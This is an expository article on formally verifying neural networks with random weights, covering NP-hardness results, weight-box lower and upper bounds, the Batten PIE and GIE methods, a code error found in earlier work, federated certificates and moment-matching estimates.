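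The claim is better supported when a network feeds its output back as its next input, because every step then acts like another set of layers. Kolesnikov and Semenova tested a network of 1,000 recurrent neurons that predicts a chaotic time series from its own earlier predictions. After training without noise, it lost the signal completely at a noise intensity of only D = 10⁻⁶, partly because a chaotic series magnifies any error. Most language models also feed their output back, and each new token becomes a fixed part of the input for the next. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares these models with diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several rounds and can commit to a token later. In tests on a cluster of 16 analog chips, the diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise.

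These recursions are not enough to certify a network. They are approximations that can underestimate the noise, so a small predicted variance does not prove that the noise in a particular network is small. Even the correct variance for every neuron would leave out the correlations between neurons, and a layer of 200 neurons has 19,900 pairs.

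## Why do verification methods for fixed networks not carry over?

Verifiers for fixed networks produce proofs, and the best of them handle networks with millions of weights. There are four obstacles to applying these tools to a stochastic network by treating its random weights as extra unknowns. Three of them would remain even with a perfect solver.

### The question for a fixed network

A verifier for fixed networks looks for an input that produces an unsafe output. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) states the general problem this way: given a network N, a set of allowed inputs and a set of outputs, is there an allowed input x such that N(x) lies in the output set? To check safety, the user chooses the unsafe outputs as the output set. If the answer is yes, the verifier can return x as a counterexample, which anyone can run through the network. If the answer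 is no, the network is safe on every allowed input.

Most leading verifiers use branch and bound. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and outputs above 1.5 are unsafe. Bound propagation gives each ReLU a range of 0 to 1, so it can only bound the sum by 2, and the proof fails. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is zero, so the sum is at most 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds for x between −1 and 0, so the network is safe.

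In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting the cases it cannot resolve into smaller ones. It can divide the input range, or assume that a particular ReLU is on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero). Once it has fixed every ReLU, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns.

Some verifiers pass this search to a mixed-integer linear solver, which accepts linear constraints and can require some variables to be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input a and output y, the encoding adds a switch z that is 0 or 1 and a helper variable s:

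a = y − s, 0 ≤ y ≤ M(1 − z), 0 ≤ s ≤ Mz

Here M is an upper bound on the absolute value of a. When z = 0, the constraints force s = 0 and y = a, so the neuron is on. When z = 1, they force y = 0 and a ≤ 0, so it is off.

The problem is NP-complete. A linear program can quickly check any proposed on/off pattern, but no known method quickly finds the right pattern for every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The hardness proof encodes logic puzzles as networks. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) computes "a or b or c", so finding a bad input can require finding values that satisfy a long list of such clauses. Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in the original 2017 proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved that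 the problem is also NP-complete for deep networks with a single input and four neurons per layer.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and verifiers often do well on others. In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) also describes a larger test on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN exceeded the time limit of 1,000 seconds per task on 5% of the 60,000 tasks.

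### Gaussian weights have no largest value

Suppose a neuron multiplies the input 2 by a random Gaussian weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and outputs above 5 are unsafe. The output exceeds 5 if the weight exceeds 2.5, which is 15 standard deviations above its mean. The probability of this is below 10⁻⁵⁰ but not zero, so a verifier that checks the worst case over all draws correctly reports that the neuron is unsafe.

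The same happens to almost any network with Gaussian weights. In a classifier with random biases in its last layer, a large enough bias makes any class win for any image. The worst-case answer is therefore "unsafe" no matter how good the classifier is.

Dropout has only finitely many patterns, but its worst case can be just as uninformative. If dropout turns off every neuron in a layer, the output no longer depends on the image. With 128 neurons and a dropout rate of 10%, this happens with probability 10⁻¹²⁸.

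### Cutting off the tails leaves a huge slack

A simple remedy is to cut off the extreme values. If we sum 100 independent standard normal weights and redraw any weight outside ±3, the largest possible sum is 300. But the sum's standard deviation is about 10, and it exceeds 50 in fewer than one draw in 250,000. To get close to 300, nearly all the weights must be near their upper limit at once. The chance that all of them exceed 2.9 is below 10⁻³²⁸.

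A better verifier cannot close this gap, because 300 is the true maximum. For n independent weights, the worst case grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation of the sum grows only with √n. The gap therefore depends on the weights being independent. If all 100 weights always took the same value, the standard deviation of the sum would be about 99, and a sum close to 300 would be merely unusual.

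Adding layers widens the gap between the worst-case output and the standard deviation. Suppose 100 inputs, all equal to 1, feed 100 ReLU neurons, and one output neuron takes a weighted sum of their values, with every weight drawn as before. The worst-case output is 100 × 3 × 300 = 90,000, while the standard deviation is about 69. The ratio between them is about 1,300, up from 30 after one layer.

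If the real weights are Gaussian, truncating them also discards draws that a certificate has to account for. All 100 weights stay within ±3 in only 76% of draws, so a proof about the truncated weights does not cover the other 24%. Keeping 99% of the draws for a network with a million weights would require truncating at about ±5.7, which makes the worst case even larger.

### Unknown weights multiply each other

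In a fixed network, an expression like 3x − 2 is linear in the unknown x. If the weight w is unknown too, wx is a product of two unknowns, and the next layer multiplies it by another unknown weight. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) give these polynomial terms as the reason mixed-integer linear methods cannot be used directly on Bayesian networks.

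One example is a network with two weights, y = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁x)), whose input is fixed at x = 1 and whose output is safe if it is at most 1. A pair of weights is unsafe if both are positive and their product exceeds 1. The boundary between safe and unsafe weights is the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which a finite set of linear constraints can only approximate. Giving each neuron its own variable does not make the constraints linear, because every connection after the first layer still multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown activation.

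Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that if each weight may take any value in its own interval, the search for an unsafe combination of weights and inputs is ∃ℝ-complete. This makes it as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Such problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and probably harder. Unless NP and ∃ℝ are equal, no reformulation can turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program of manageable size.

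The proof uses networks with no activation function. If their weights are fixed, a linear program answers the question quickly. With input 1 and unknown weights a and b in consecutive layers, the output is ab, so requiring an output of 1 imposes the equation ab = 1. Together with sums such as a + b = c, such equations can encode any polynomial system. The result holds even if the intervals shrink as the network grows, so more precise hardware would not remove the difficulty. The result requires that two connections can share one stored weight, as in convolutional layers. Without sharing, the complexity is an open question.

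A perfect solver for polynomial problems would overcome this obstacle. Methods that search for safe weight boxes rely on bound propagation, which already avoids the obstacle but gives looser bounds.

### One counterexample does not refute a probability

Suppose the specification is that at least 99% of weight draws are safe on every input in T, and a verifier finds a weight vector w and an input x that produce a bad output. One bad output is enough to prove a fixed network unsafe, but here it shows only that w fails, and w has probability zero if the weight distribution is continuous. Refuting the specification requires a set of failing weight vectors with a total probability above 1%, and each of them may fail on a different input.

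If the verifier found no counterexample, the specification would hold with probability 1. But with Gaussian weights there is nearly always a counterexample, so the verifier almost never returns this result, which is the only informative one.

To refute a bound of δ on the failure probability at each input, it is enough to find one input where that probability exceeds δ, but a single run cannot show that it does. For decision robustness, the evidence must be an average over all draws.

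Yes/no answers leave out the same information when the weights are fixed and only the inputs vary. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a verifier gives the same answer for a network with one unsafe input as for a network with thousands. Its exact method for counting unsafe inputs uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any unsafe input and whether it contains any safe one. If it contains both, the method halves the region and repeats the checks on each half. For a tiny network with two inputs, it counts 8,951 unsafe points on a grid of 10,201, or 87.7%. The number of verifier calls grows so fast that the method is impractical for even moderately large networks.

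### How hard is the exact probability?

Let C be the set of weight vectors that are safe on all of T, and let q be the probability density of the weights. As Wicker and colleagues showed in 2020, probabilistic robustness is the integral of q over C:

P_safe = ∫_C q(w) dw

Verifying a fixed network means deciding whether its weight vector belongs to C, which is already hard. A fixed network is a stochastic network with no noise, so its P_safe is either 0 or 1, and determining which requires solving this same problem. Computing P_safe exactly is therefore also hard in general.

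*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification remains hard when noise is added to a network's parameters, even though one might hope the noise would destroy the delicate constructions in the hardness proofs. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), clipped and rounded, and is applied once to every weight and bias before verification starts. Unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems quickly, no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every network of this kind.

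Soltanalian's question is still about inputs, because the verifier sees the weights after the noise has acted, like an engineer who has measured the permanent errors of a finished chip. But the construction also shows that P_safe is hard to estimate. The noise changes the safe or unsafe verdict with probability below 0.0004, so each of these noisy networks is safe in either more than 99.96% of draws or fewer than 0.04%. Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, so even estimating P_safe to within 40 percentage points is NP-hard in the worst case. Sampling weight vectors does not remove the difficulty, because each sampled network still has to be checked on all inputs.

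Other results concern #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the unsafe inputs of a network is #P-complete for fixed weights and a finite grid of inputs. Bournez and colleagues prove that counting the inputs with output zero is #P-complete with only three neurons per layer, for fixed weights and a particular finite set of inputs. It is not known whether their result extends to all real inputs between 0 and 1. For networks of any width, *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a #P-hardness result for computing the volume of a continuous set of inputs that satisfy a property.

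None of these theorems is about random weights, but a related result applies to a single random neuron. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Approximation Scheme for Approximating a Sum of Random Variables* (Li and Shi, 2013) studies the probability that a sum of independent whole-number random variables is at most a given limit. Computing this probability exactly is #P-hard. A neuron under dropout is an instance of this problem. Suppose its three inputs contribute 2, 3 and 5 when they are on, and each is on half the time. The sum is at most 5 in five of the eight patterns, so the probability is 62.5%. With 100 inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. A table of partial sums avoids listing them all if the contributions are small whole numbers, but it becomes too large if the contributions have many digits.

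This hardness has limits. Li and Shi give an efficient algorithm that approximates the probability to within any chosen relative error. *Extremal Probability Bounds in Combinatorial Optimization* (2021) notes that a simple recursion computes it exactly in polynomial time if every variable is either 0 or 1. For Gaussian weights and a fixed input, the sum is itself Gaussian, and a standard formula gives the probability. The difficulty then begins with the activation function and the next layer. A certificate also needs only a bound on the correct side of the exact value, and the hardness results do not rule out good bounds for particular trained networks.

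### What current verifiers prove

In VNN-COMP, a verifier earns 10 points for either proving that a property holds or giving a valid counterexample, and it loses 150 for a wrong result. The organisers check a counterexample by running the submitted input through the network in a fixed software environment. This check works only if the same input always gives the same output, up to small numerical differences.

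Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of the 30 scored benchmarks in the 2026 competition. None of the 23 has random weights or a probabilistic property, although some descriptions could suggest otherwise. The image generators in the cGAN benchmark take a "noise vector" of four numbers, but the verifier treats it as an ordinary input within small ranges. The traffic sign benchmark uses "BNNs", which here means binarized rather than Bayesian networks, with weights of +1 or −1. The overview lists dropout for a set of aircraft maintenance networks, but their full description mentions only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU.

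The seven benchmarks without a description cannot include queries about probabilities, because all 30 benchmarks write their queries in VNN-LIB 2.0. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines this language formally. A query declares one or more networks and lists conditions on their inputs, outputs and hidden values. The conditions can use "and", "or", comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication, but the grammar has no probability distributions and no operator for the probability of an event. Each network stands for one mathematical function, and a query is true if some choice of inputs satisfies all the conditions.

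A user could declare a random weight as an extra input with upper and lower limits, but the verifier would then check the worst case within those limits. Two entrants in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer probabilistic guarantees through conformal prediction, a statistical method based on samples. Those guarantees applied to fixed networks in the competition, so the uncertainty was in the verifier's answer and not in the network.

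VNN-LIB 2.0 can handle a useful special case, in which a set of, say, 20 equally weighted samples stands in for a Bayesian posterior. A user can declare 20 networks, require them all to receive the same input, and search for an input on which their summed class probabilities favour a wrong class. If none exists, decision robustness holds for this set. For probabilistic robustness, the user can verify the 20 networks one at a time and count the safe ones. Both approaches give exact answers for the set if the verifier finishes, but the first amounts to verifying a network 20 times as large.

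## Can one certify a random network by finding sets of safe weights?

One can, but so far only for small networks whose weights vary very little. In 2020, Wicker and colleagues proposed a method that searches for weight boxes in which every network is safe on all of T and adds up the probabilities of these boxes. The total is a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They developed the method for Bayesian neural networks, but it works for any one-time weight noise with a known distribution, such as the programming errors of an analog chip.

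### From random draws to a lower bound

The user chooses a number of draws N and a margin γ. The algorithm then repeats four steps N times:

1. Draw a weight vector from the distribution.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight range up to γ of its standard deviations to either side.
3. Use bound propagation to find limits on the outputs for all inputs in T and all weights in the box at once.
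4. Keep the box if every output within these limits is safe, and discard it otherwise.

At the end, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of the boxes it has kept. If the weights are independent and Gaussian, with means μ_j and standard deviations σ_j, a box in which weight j ranges from l_j to u_j has the probability

P(box) = ∏_j [ Φ((u_j − μ_j)/σ_j) − Φ((l_j − μ_j)/σ_j) ]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z.

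The proof that the sum is a lower bound is short. Let C again be the set of weight vectors that are safe on all of T. Bound propagation never makes the range of outputs too small, so each kept box B_i lies inside C, and so does the union of all M kept boxes. If the boxes are disjoint, their probabilities add up to the probability of the union:

Σ P(B_i) = P(B_1 ∪ … ∪ B_M) ≤ P(C) = P_safe

The random draws only determine which sets of weights the algorithm checks. An unlucky set of draws gives a low bound but never a false one, so the result holds with certainty, unlike a statistical certificate.

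If two boxes overlap, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice. The overlap is itself a box, so one can compute its probability with the same formula and subtract it. With more than two boxes, subtracting every pairwise overlap still leaves a valid lower bound. This bound is one of the Bonferroni inequalities, which Wicker and colleagues used for overlapping boxes in 2023.

The number of boxes that pass the check depends on how tight the limits are. Interval bound propagation keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, so it loses the relations between neurons. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, a weight w lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and a later neuron computes wx − x. The intervals for wx and x are 0 to 1.1 and 0 to 1, so interval propagation gives a range of −1 to 1.1 for the difference, while the true range is −0.1 to 0.1.

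Linear bound propagation avoids this loss by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of numbers. For a weight between w_L and w_U and an activation z of at least z_L, it uses

w_L z + w z_L − w_L z_L ≤ wz ≤ w_U z + w z_L − w_U z_L

The left inequality follows from (w − w_L)(z − z_L) ≥ 0, and the right one from (w_U − w)(z − z_L) ≥ 0. In the example, the two inequalities become 0.9x ≤ wx ≤ 1.1x, and subtracting x gives the exact range, −0.1 to 0.1. In the 2020 tests on an aircraft collision avoidance network, linear propagation took about five times as long as interval propagation.

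### A network with two weights

Batten and colleagues illustrate the method with the two-weight network y = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁)), where the weights are independent standard normals and the output is safe if it is at most 1. The network is small enough to check the method by hand.

The product of two independent standard normal numbers exceeds 1 with probability 0.1045, and in half of these cases both numbers are positive. Only those draws are unsafe, so the failure probability is 0.052 and the exact probabilistic robustness is 0.948.

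A natural first choice is the box where both weights lie between −1 and 1. ReLU(w₁) is then between 0 and 1, and its product with w₂ is between −1 and 1. The output is therefore between 0 and 1, so the box is safe. Each weight falls in its interval with probability 0.683, so the lower bound is 0.683² = 0.466, about half the true value.

Boxes that fit the shape of the safe region work better. They can even be infinite, since a negative w₁ makes the output zero for any w₂.

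| Box | Probability | Lower bound so far |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ ≤ 0, any w₂ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| w₁ > 0, w₂ ≤ 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Both weights between 0 and 1 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| One weight between 0 and 0.5, the other between 1 and 2 (two boxes) | 0.052 | 0.919 |

More and smaller boxes under the curve w₁w₂ = 1 would bring the bound as close to 0.948 as one likes. With two weights this takes a few dozen boxes.

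### Unsafe boxes give an upper bound

A lower bound of 0.867 doesn't show whether the remaining 13% of draws are unsafe or merely unproven. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues added an upper bound that comes from boxes in which every network fails. If K_1, K_2 and so on are disjoint unsafe boxes, then

P_safe ≤ 1 − Σ P(K_i)

To find such a box, the algorithm draws a weight vector and runs an ordinary adversarial attack on it, searching T for an input that produces a wrong answer. It then propagates this input and the whole weight box through the network to bound the outputs. If every output within these bounds is unsafe, all networks in the box fail on that input. Different boxes may use different inputs, because a draw counts as unsafe if it fails anywhere in T.

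This solves the problem that a single bad weight vector has probability zero and so cannot disprove a claim about probabilistic robustness. In the two-weight network, the box in which both weights exceed 1 is unsafe and has probability 0.025, so probabilistic robustness is at most 0.975. The table gives a lower bound of 0.919, so the true value is between 0.919 and 0.975.

### Bounding the averaged prediction

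The 2023 method also covers decision robustness, which concerns the class probabilities averaged over all draws. Here the boxes need not be safe. For each box J_i, bound propagation gives a number m_i such that the probability of class c is at least m_i for all inputs in T and all weights in the box. Then, for every x in T,

E_w[ probability of class c ] ≥ Σ P(J_i) m_i

To prove this, we can split the average into the part from each box and the part from all other weights. Box J_i contributes at least P(J_i) m_i, and the other weights contribute at least zero because a probability cannot be negative. For an upper bound, we replace m_i with a maximum M_i and set the probability to 1 for the other weights.

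Suppose one box of weights has probability 0.6 and gives the right class a probability of at least 0.9, and another has probability 0.3 and gives it at least 0.7. The averaged probability of the right class is then at least 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. This is above one half, so the decision is correct on all of T, even though the boxes leave out a tenth of the weight draws.

Wicker and colleagues state that the same bound works for regression, where the output is a number instead of a class. But with Gaussian weights and an unbounded output, draws outside the boxes can produce arbitrarily large outputs, which makes the bound infinite.

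The problem disappears if the posterior consists of a finite list of sampled weight vectors. Each box is then a single point with a known probability, and together the points cover the whole posterior. In the 2023 tests, this was also faster, taking 0.073 seconds per bound compared with 0.544 seconds for a Gaussian posterior.

### Why a thousand weights are harder than two

When weights are independent, the probability that they all fall inside a box is the product of each weight's probability of falling inside its own interval. A standard normal weight stays within 3 standard deviations of its mean 99.73% of the time, but 1,000 such weights all do so in about 6.7% of draws. A single box of this width therefore cannot certify a probability of safety higher than about 6.7%. Batten and colleagues use this calculation to show that the bound shrinks exponentially toward zero as the network grows.

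Adding more boxes of the same size soon becomes impractical. With a margin of one standard deviation, no box over 1,000 weights has a probability above about 10⁻¹⁶⁶, so covering even 1% of the draws would take more than 10¹⁶³ boxes. Wicker and colleagues (2023) say that the number of samples has to grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons. That estimate is far too low for boxes with a fixed margin.

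Wider boxes help, but their position also matters. For a network with a million weights, a box extending 6 standard deviations either side of the mean contains about 99.8% of the draws. However, the algorithm centres its boxes on random draws, and a typical draw differs from the mean by roughly one standard deviation in every weight. A box of the same size around a typical draw contains less than a billionth of the probability. With 1,000 weights and a margin of 3 standard deviations, moving the centre from the mean to a typical draw reduces the probability from 6.7% to around 10⁻¹⁶.

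One wide box around the mean would cover nearly all draws, so the main obstacle is proving that such a box is safe, not the number of weights. For example, if a neuron has 500 inputs, all equal to 1, and its weights range over 6 standard deviations to either side of their means, the interval for its sum extends 3,000 standard deviations of a single weight in each direction. If each weight has a standard deviation of 0.00001, the interval is ±0.03, which a classifier can easily tolerate. At 0.001 it is ±3, and at 0.1 it is ±300, although the standard deviation of the sum is then only about 2.2. Later layers multiply these ranges by further uncertain weights.

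Other uses of the technique have the same limit. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) uses bounds on sets of weights to find ways to retrain a network without losing what it could do before. It notes that interval propagation can give very loose bounds even for moderately sized networks. An earlier method that relied on interval propagation would need vanishingly small learning rates for medium-sized networks.

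### Letting the boxes grow

A fixed margin wastes many draws. In the two-weight network, suppose the algorithm draws the point (0.5, 0.5) and uses a margin of 1. Both weights then range from −0.5 to 1.5, so the largest output is 2.25 and the algorithm discards the whole box. With a margin of 0.25, the box passes but covers only 3% of the draws.

Batten and colleagues proposed two algorithms that adapt the size of the box to each draw. Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE) starts with a small box, enlarges it step by step until the safety check fails, then keeps the last safe box. From (0.5, 0.5) in steps of 0.25, it reaches the box from 0 to 1 in both weights, which has a probability of 11.7%.

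Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE) enlarges the box faster in directions that make the output safer. It finds these directions from the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight affects the output. Around (0.5, 0.5), lowering either weight lowers the output, so GIE can take steps of 0.5 downwards and 0.25 upwards. After two steps, both weights range from −0.5 to 1, and the box has a probability of 28.4%.

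PIE never does worse than fixed boxes with the same draws and the same starting width, because its first box is the fixed one. Batten and colleagues state the same result for GIE, but their argument has a gap, because the first GIE box is already larger than the fixed box and may fail where the fixed box passes. For example, the gradient is zero in both weights around the draw (−0.1, 0). The fixed box with margin 1 is safe, with a largest output of 0.9. If GIE doubles the width in all flat directions, the outputs in its first box reach 3.8, and GIE gets no safe box from this draw.

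In experiments, GIE did at least as well as the other two methods. The table gives the average certified lower bound over test images. Each method could make the same number of bound propagation calls per image, and Batten and colleagues tuned the margin of the fixed boxes for each network. The name 2x256 means two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. All networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST except the last, which classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

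| Network | Allowed change per pixel | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1x256 | 0.025 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| 1x512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2x256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 2x512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2x1024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2x50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| 2x150 | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
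| Convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

Computing the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time. For one CIFAR-10 image, using them raised the certified bound from 36.5% to 97.8%. But none of the methods certified anything for the 2x1024 network, which has about 1.9 million weights. In the convolutional network, only the last three layers are random. With an allowed change of zero, the certificate covers only the unaltered photograph.

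The first six networks come from the 2020 study, and their weights have standard deviations of only about 0.00001, so they are nearly fixed. In the 1x256 network, the bound was above 99.9% or below 0.1% for 89.1% of the correctly classified images, much like the yes-or-no results of a verifier for fixed networks. Batten and colleagues therefore trained the 2x50 and 2x150 networks with standard deviations of about 0.001, a hundred times larger. The method also worked well on these two, which shows that it can handle more randomness, at least in networks with 50 to 150 neurons per layer.

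### Published bounds that do not hold

While preparing this comparison, Batten and colleagues found an error in the 2020 paper's code. The published algorithm is correct, but the code adds and multiplies in the wrong order. For each weight, the code merges the intervals from all safe boxes and computes the probability that the weight falls in the merged set. It then multiplies these probabilities across all weights.

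In the two-weight network, suppose one box has w₁ ranging from 0 to 0.5 and w₂ from 0 to 2, and another has the ranges swapped. Both boxes are safe, and together they contain 14.6% of the draws. The faulty calculation lets both weights range from 0 to 2 and gives 22.8%, but this larger box includes unsafe points such as (2, 2), where the output is 4.

Batten and colleagues asked two machine learning experts to check the code without hinting at an error, and both found the same one. The original 2020 results are therefore overestimates, and the bounds of at least 0.97 that Wicker and colleagues reported for the collision avoidance network are unreliable. The results in the table above come from corrected code.

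Some results in the 2023 paper by Wicker and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with its own formula. In a second collision avoidance study, they divided the inputs into 1.8 million regions and reported a probabilistic robustness above 0.98 for 74% of them and below 0.05 for about 21%. They stated that they used five boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. A network with four inputs, 125 hidden neurons and five outputs has 1,255 weights and biases. Under a Gaussian posterior with independent weights, five such boxes together contain less than a millionth of the probability, so they cannot prove a lower bound of 0.98 or an upper bound of 0.05.

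The same objection applies to the paper's traffic sign network, including the bound of 0.81 for the speed limit sign. The network has 471,000 parameters, so three boxes with a margin of 3 standard deviations would give a lower bound of practically zero. Either the paper misstates the settings or the code does not compute the formula. Merging the intervals of each weight, as in the 2020 code, would inflate the results in this way, but one cannot tell from the arithmetic alone whether this happened. None of this affects the proofs of the bounds or the certificates for finite lists of weight vectors.

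### When several parties each certify their own network

In federated learning, several clients each train a network on their own data and send only the weights to a server, which combines them into one network, commonly by taking a weighted average (FedAvg). *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to certificates when each client has a Bayesian network and the server averages once.

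The clients' certificates do not carry over to the average, because the average of two safe weight vectors can be unsafe. In the two-weight network, (4, 0.2) and (0.2, 4) both give an output of 0.8, but their average, (2.1, 2.1), gives 4.41. Two clients could therefore each certify nearly all of their draws, while the combined network almost always fails.

Mohammadi and colleagues let each client send a few disjoint boxes of weights with their probabilities. The server picks one box from each client and averages their limits. The resulting box contains exactly the possible averages of weights from the chosen boxes. The server checks it by interval propagation and, if it is safe, adds the product of the chosen boxes' probabilities to its bound. The product is correct if the clients draw their weights independently, and the server can add the products because different combinations of boxes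 are disjoint events.

The server can instead certify the averaged distribution directly. An average of independent Gaussian weights is also Gaussian, so the server can compute its mean and variance and search that distribution for safe boxes. On small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the combined certificates averaged between 22.5% and 46.9%, depending on the network and dataset. Direct certificates averaged between 72.6% and 91.2% for FedAvg, and between 72.1% and 91.4% when a second way of combining the clients' distributions is included.

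Part of this gap arises because averaging the weights of five clients divides their standard deviation by √5, while averaging five boxes of equal width leaves the width unchanged. A margin of 7 standard deviations for each client thus becomes a margin of almost 16 for the averaged network, and the server has to prove a much wider box safe than the direct method does. Multiplying the probabilities also lowers the bound. If each of five clients contributes one box with a probability of 93%, the bound cannot exceed 70%. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With eight boxes per client, five clients have 32,768 combinations, of which the server checked at most 20,000.

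As in most of the 2020 networks, the standard deviation of the weights is 0.00001. Mohammadi and colleagues set this value after training, so it doesn't reflect the uncertainty the clients learned. They describe the experiment as a controlled study of how certificates combine.

The direct results also show the dimension problem. In one group of settings for a network with 128 hidden neurons, every sampled weight vector passed the safety check, yet the direct certificate was 92.74%. This network has 101,770 weights and biases, so a box with a margin of 7 around a typical draw contains only about 93% of the probability. The missing 7% therefore probably comes from the size of the box and not from unsafe networks.

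### Training networks that are easier to certify

Instead of improving the search for boxes, one can change the training so that the posterior favours networks that pass the check. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, did this by changing the likelihood, the function that measures how well a weight vector explains the training data. For an image x with correct label y, they replaced the usual probability of y with a mixture:

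λ · p(y | x, w) + (1 − λ) · p_worst(y | x, w)

Here p_worst is a lower bound, computed by interval propagation, on the probability of y for any image within a small distance of x. With λ = 0.25, the worst case counts three times as much as the original image. A weight vector that classifies the training images correctly but fails on slightly altered ones therefore gets less posterior probability.

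They tested this on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. After ordinary training, they could certify none of the test images. After training on adversarial examples, the networks withstood a standard attack on about 80% of the images, but the certified share was still zero. Training with the new likelihood raised it to as much as 75%, depending on how they approximated the posterior. On CIFAR-10, they certified up to 50% of the images for changes of up to 1/255.

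These certificates cover the average prediction of a fixed list of sampled weight vectors, without using weight boxes. Only the inputs vary during bound propagation, so having many weights does little harm. Wicker and colleagues point out that the guarantee becomes statistical if the system draws new weights for every prediction.

Training of this kind can substantially reduce accuracy. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues tested it on two classes of traffic signs. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 98%, but they could not certify any images. With the robust likelihood, accuracy fell to 72%, and they reported certificates for 53.8% of the 250 images they tested, though the objection above about box sizes applies to these certificates.

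## Can the output distribution be computed with a proven error?

A digit classifier with two hidden layers of 128 neurons has 118,282 weights and biases, and a weight box needs an interval for each. But each hidden layer outputs only 128 numbers, so it could be easier to follow their distribution from layer to layer. This works well for networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, the approximations often stay accurate, but the proven error bound grows quickly.

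An exact formula for the output distribution exists but is rarely usable. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, write the output density of a network with random inputs as a multiple integral, and note that it may be intractable to compute. They therefore replace each activation function with a straight line. The resulting approximation matched their simulations well but is not a bound.

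### Moment matching

Moment matching keeps the mean of every neuron and the covariance of every pair of neurons, and discards everything else about the distribution. The variance recursions keep much less, since they describe a whole layer with one or two numbers.

Each layer takes two steps. The first computes the means and covariances of the weighted sums. If the weights and bias of a neuron are independent of each other and of its inputs x_j, its weighted sum y has the variance

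Var(y) = Var(b) + Σ_j E[x_j²] Var(w_j) + Σ_j Σ_l E[w_j] E[w_l] Cov(x_j, x_l)

This is a special case of a rule in Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*. It is exact whenever the input means and covariances are exact, regardless of the inputs' distribution.

The second step assumes that the weighted sums are Gaussian and computes their means and covariances after the activation function. For a ReLU neuron whose weighted sum has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the output has

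mean m = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

variance = (μ² + σ²) Φ(μ/σ) + μσ φ(μ/σ) − m²

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal number is below z.

The covariance of two ReLU outputs is harder to compute. Many earlier methods approximated it or set it to zero. Wright and colleagues express it as an infinite series in the correlation of the two weighted sums, so a program has to truncate the series. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives closed formulas for the covariance with ReLU and four other activation functions. The formulas also cover residual layers, which add a linear function of their input to their output.

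### Why the result is only an estimate

Suppose a weighted sum is standard normal. The formulas give the exact mean and standard deviation after ReLU, which are about 0.399 and 0.584. But the output is exactly 0 half the time and otherwise follows the positive half of the bell curve. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would be negative 25% of the time. It would exceed 3 with a probability of about 0.0004%, compared with 0.13% for the real output. If outputs above 3 are unsafe, the Gaussian understates the failure probability by a factor of about 300.

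The next layer adds up many such outputs, and a sum of many independent terms is close to normal. Wright and colleagues mention this as a loose justification for the Gaussian assumption. The justification fails for shared noise, because the sum of 100 copies of one ReLU output has the same lopsided shape as a single copy. Even for independent noise, it gives little information about the rare large values that a certificate has to cover.

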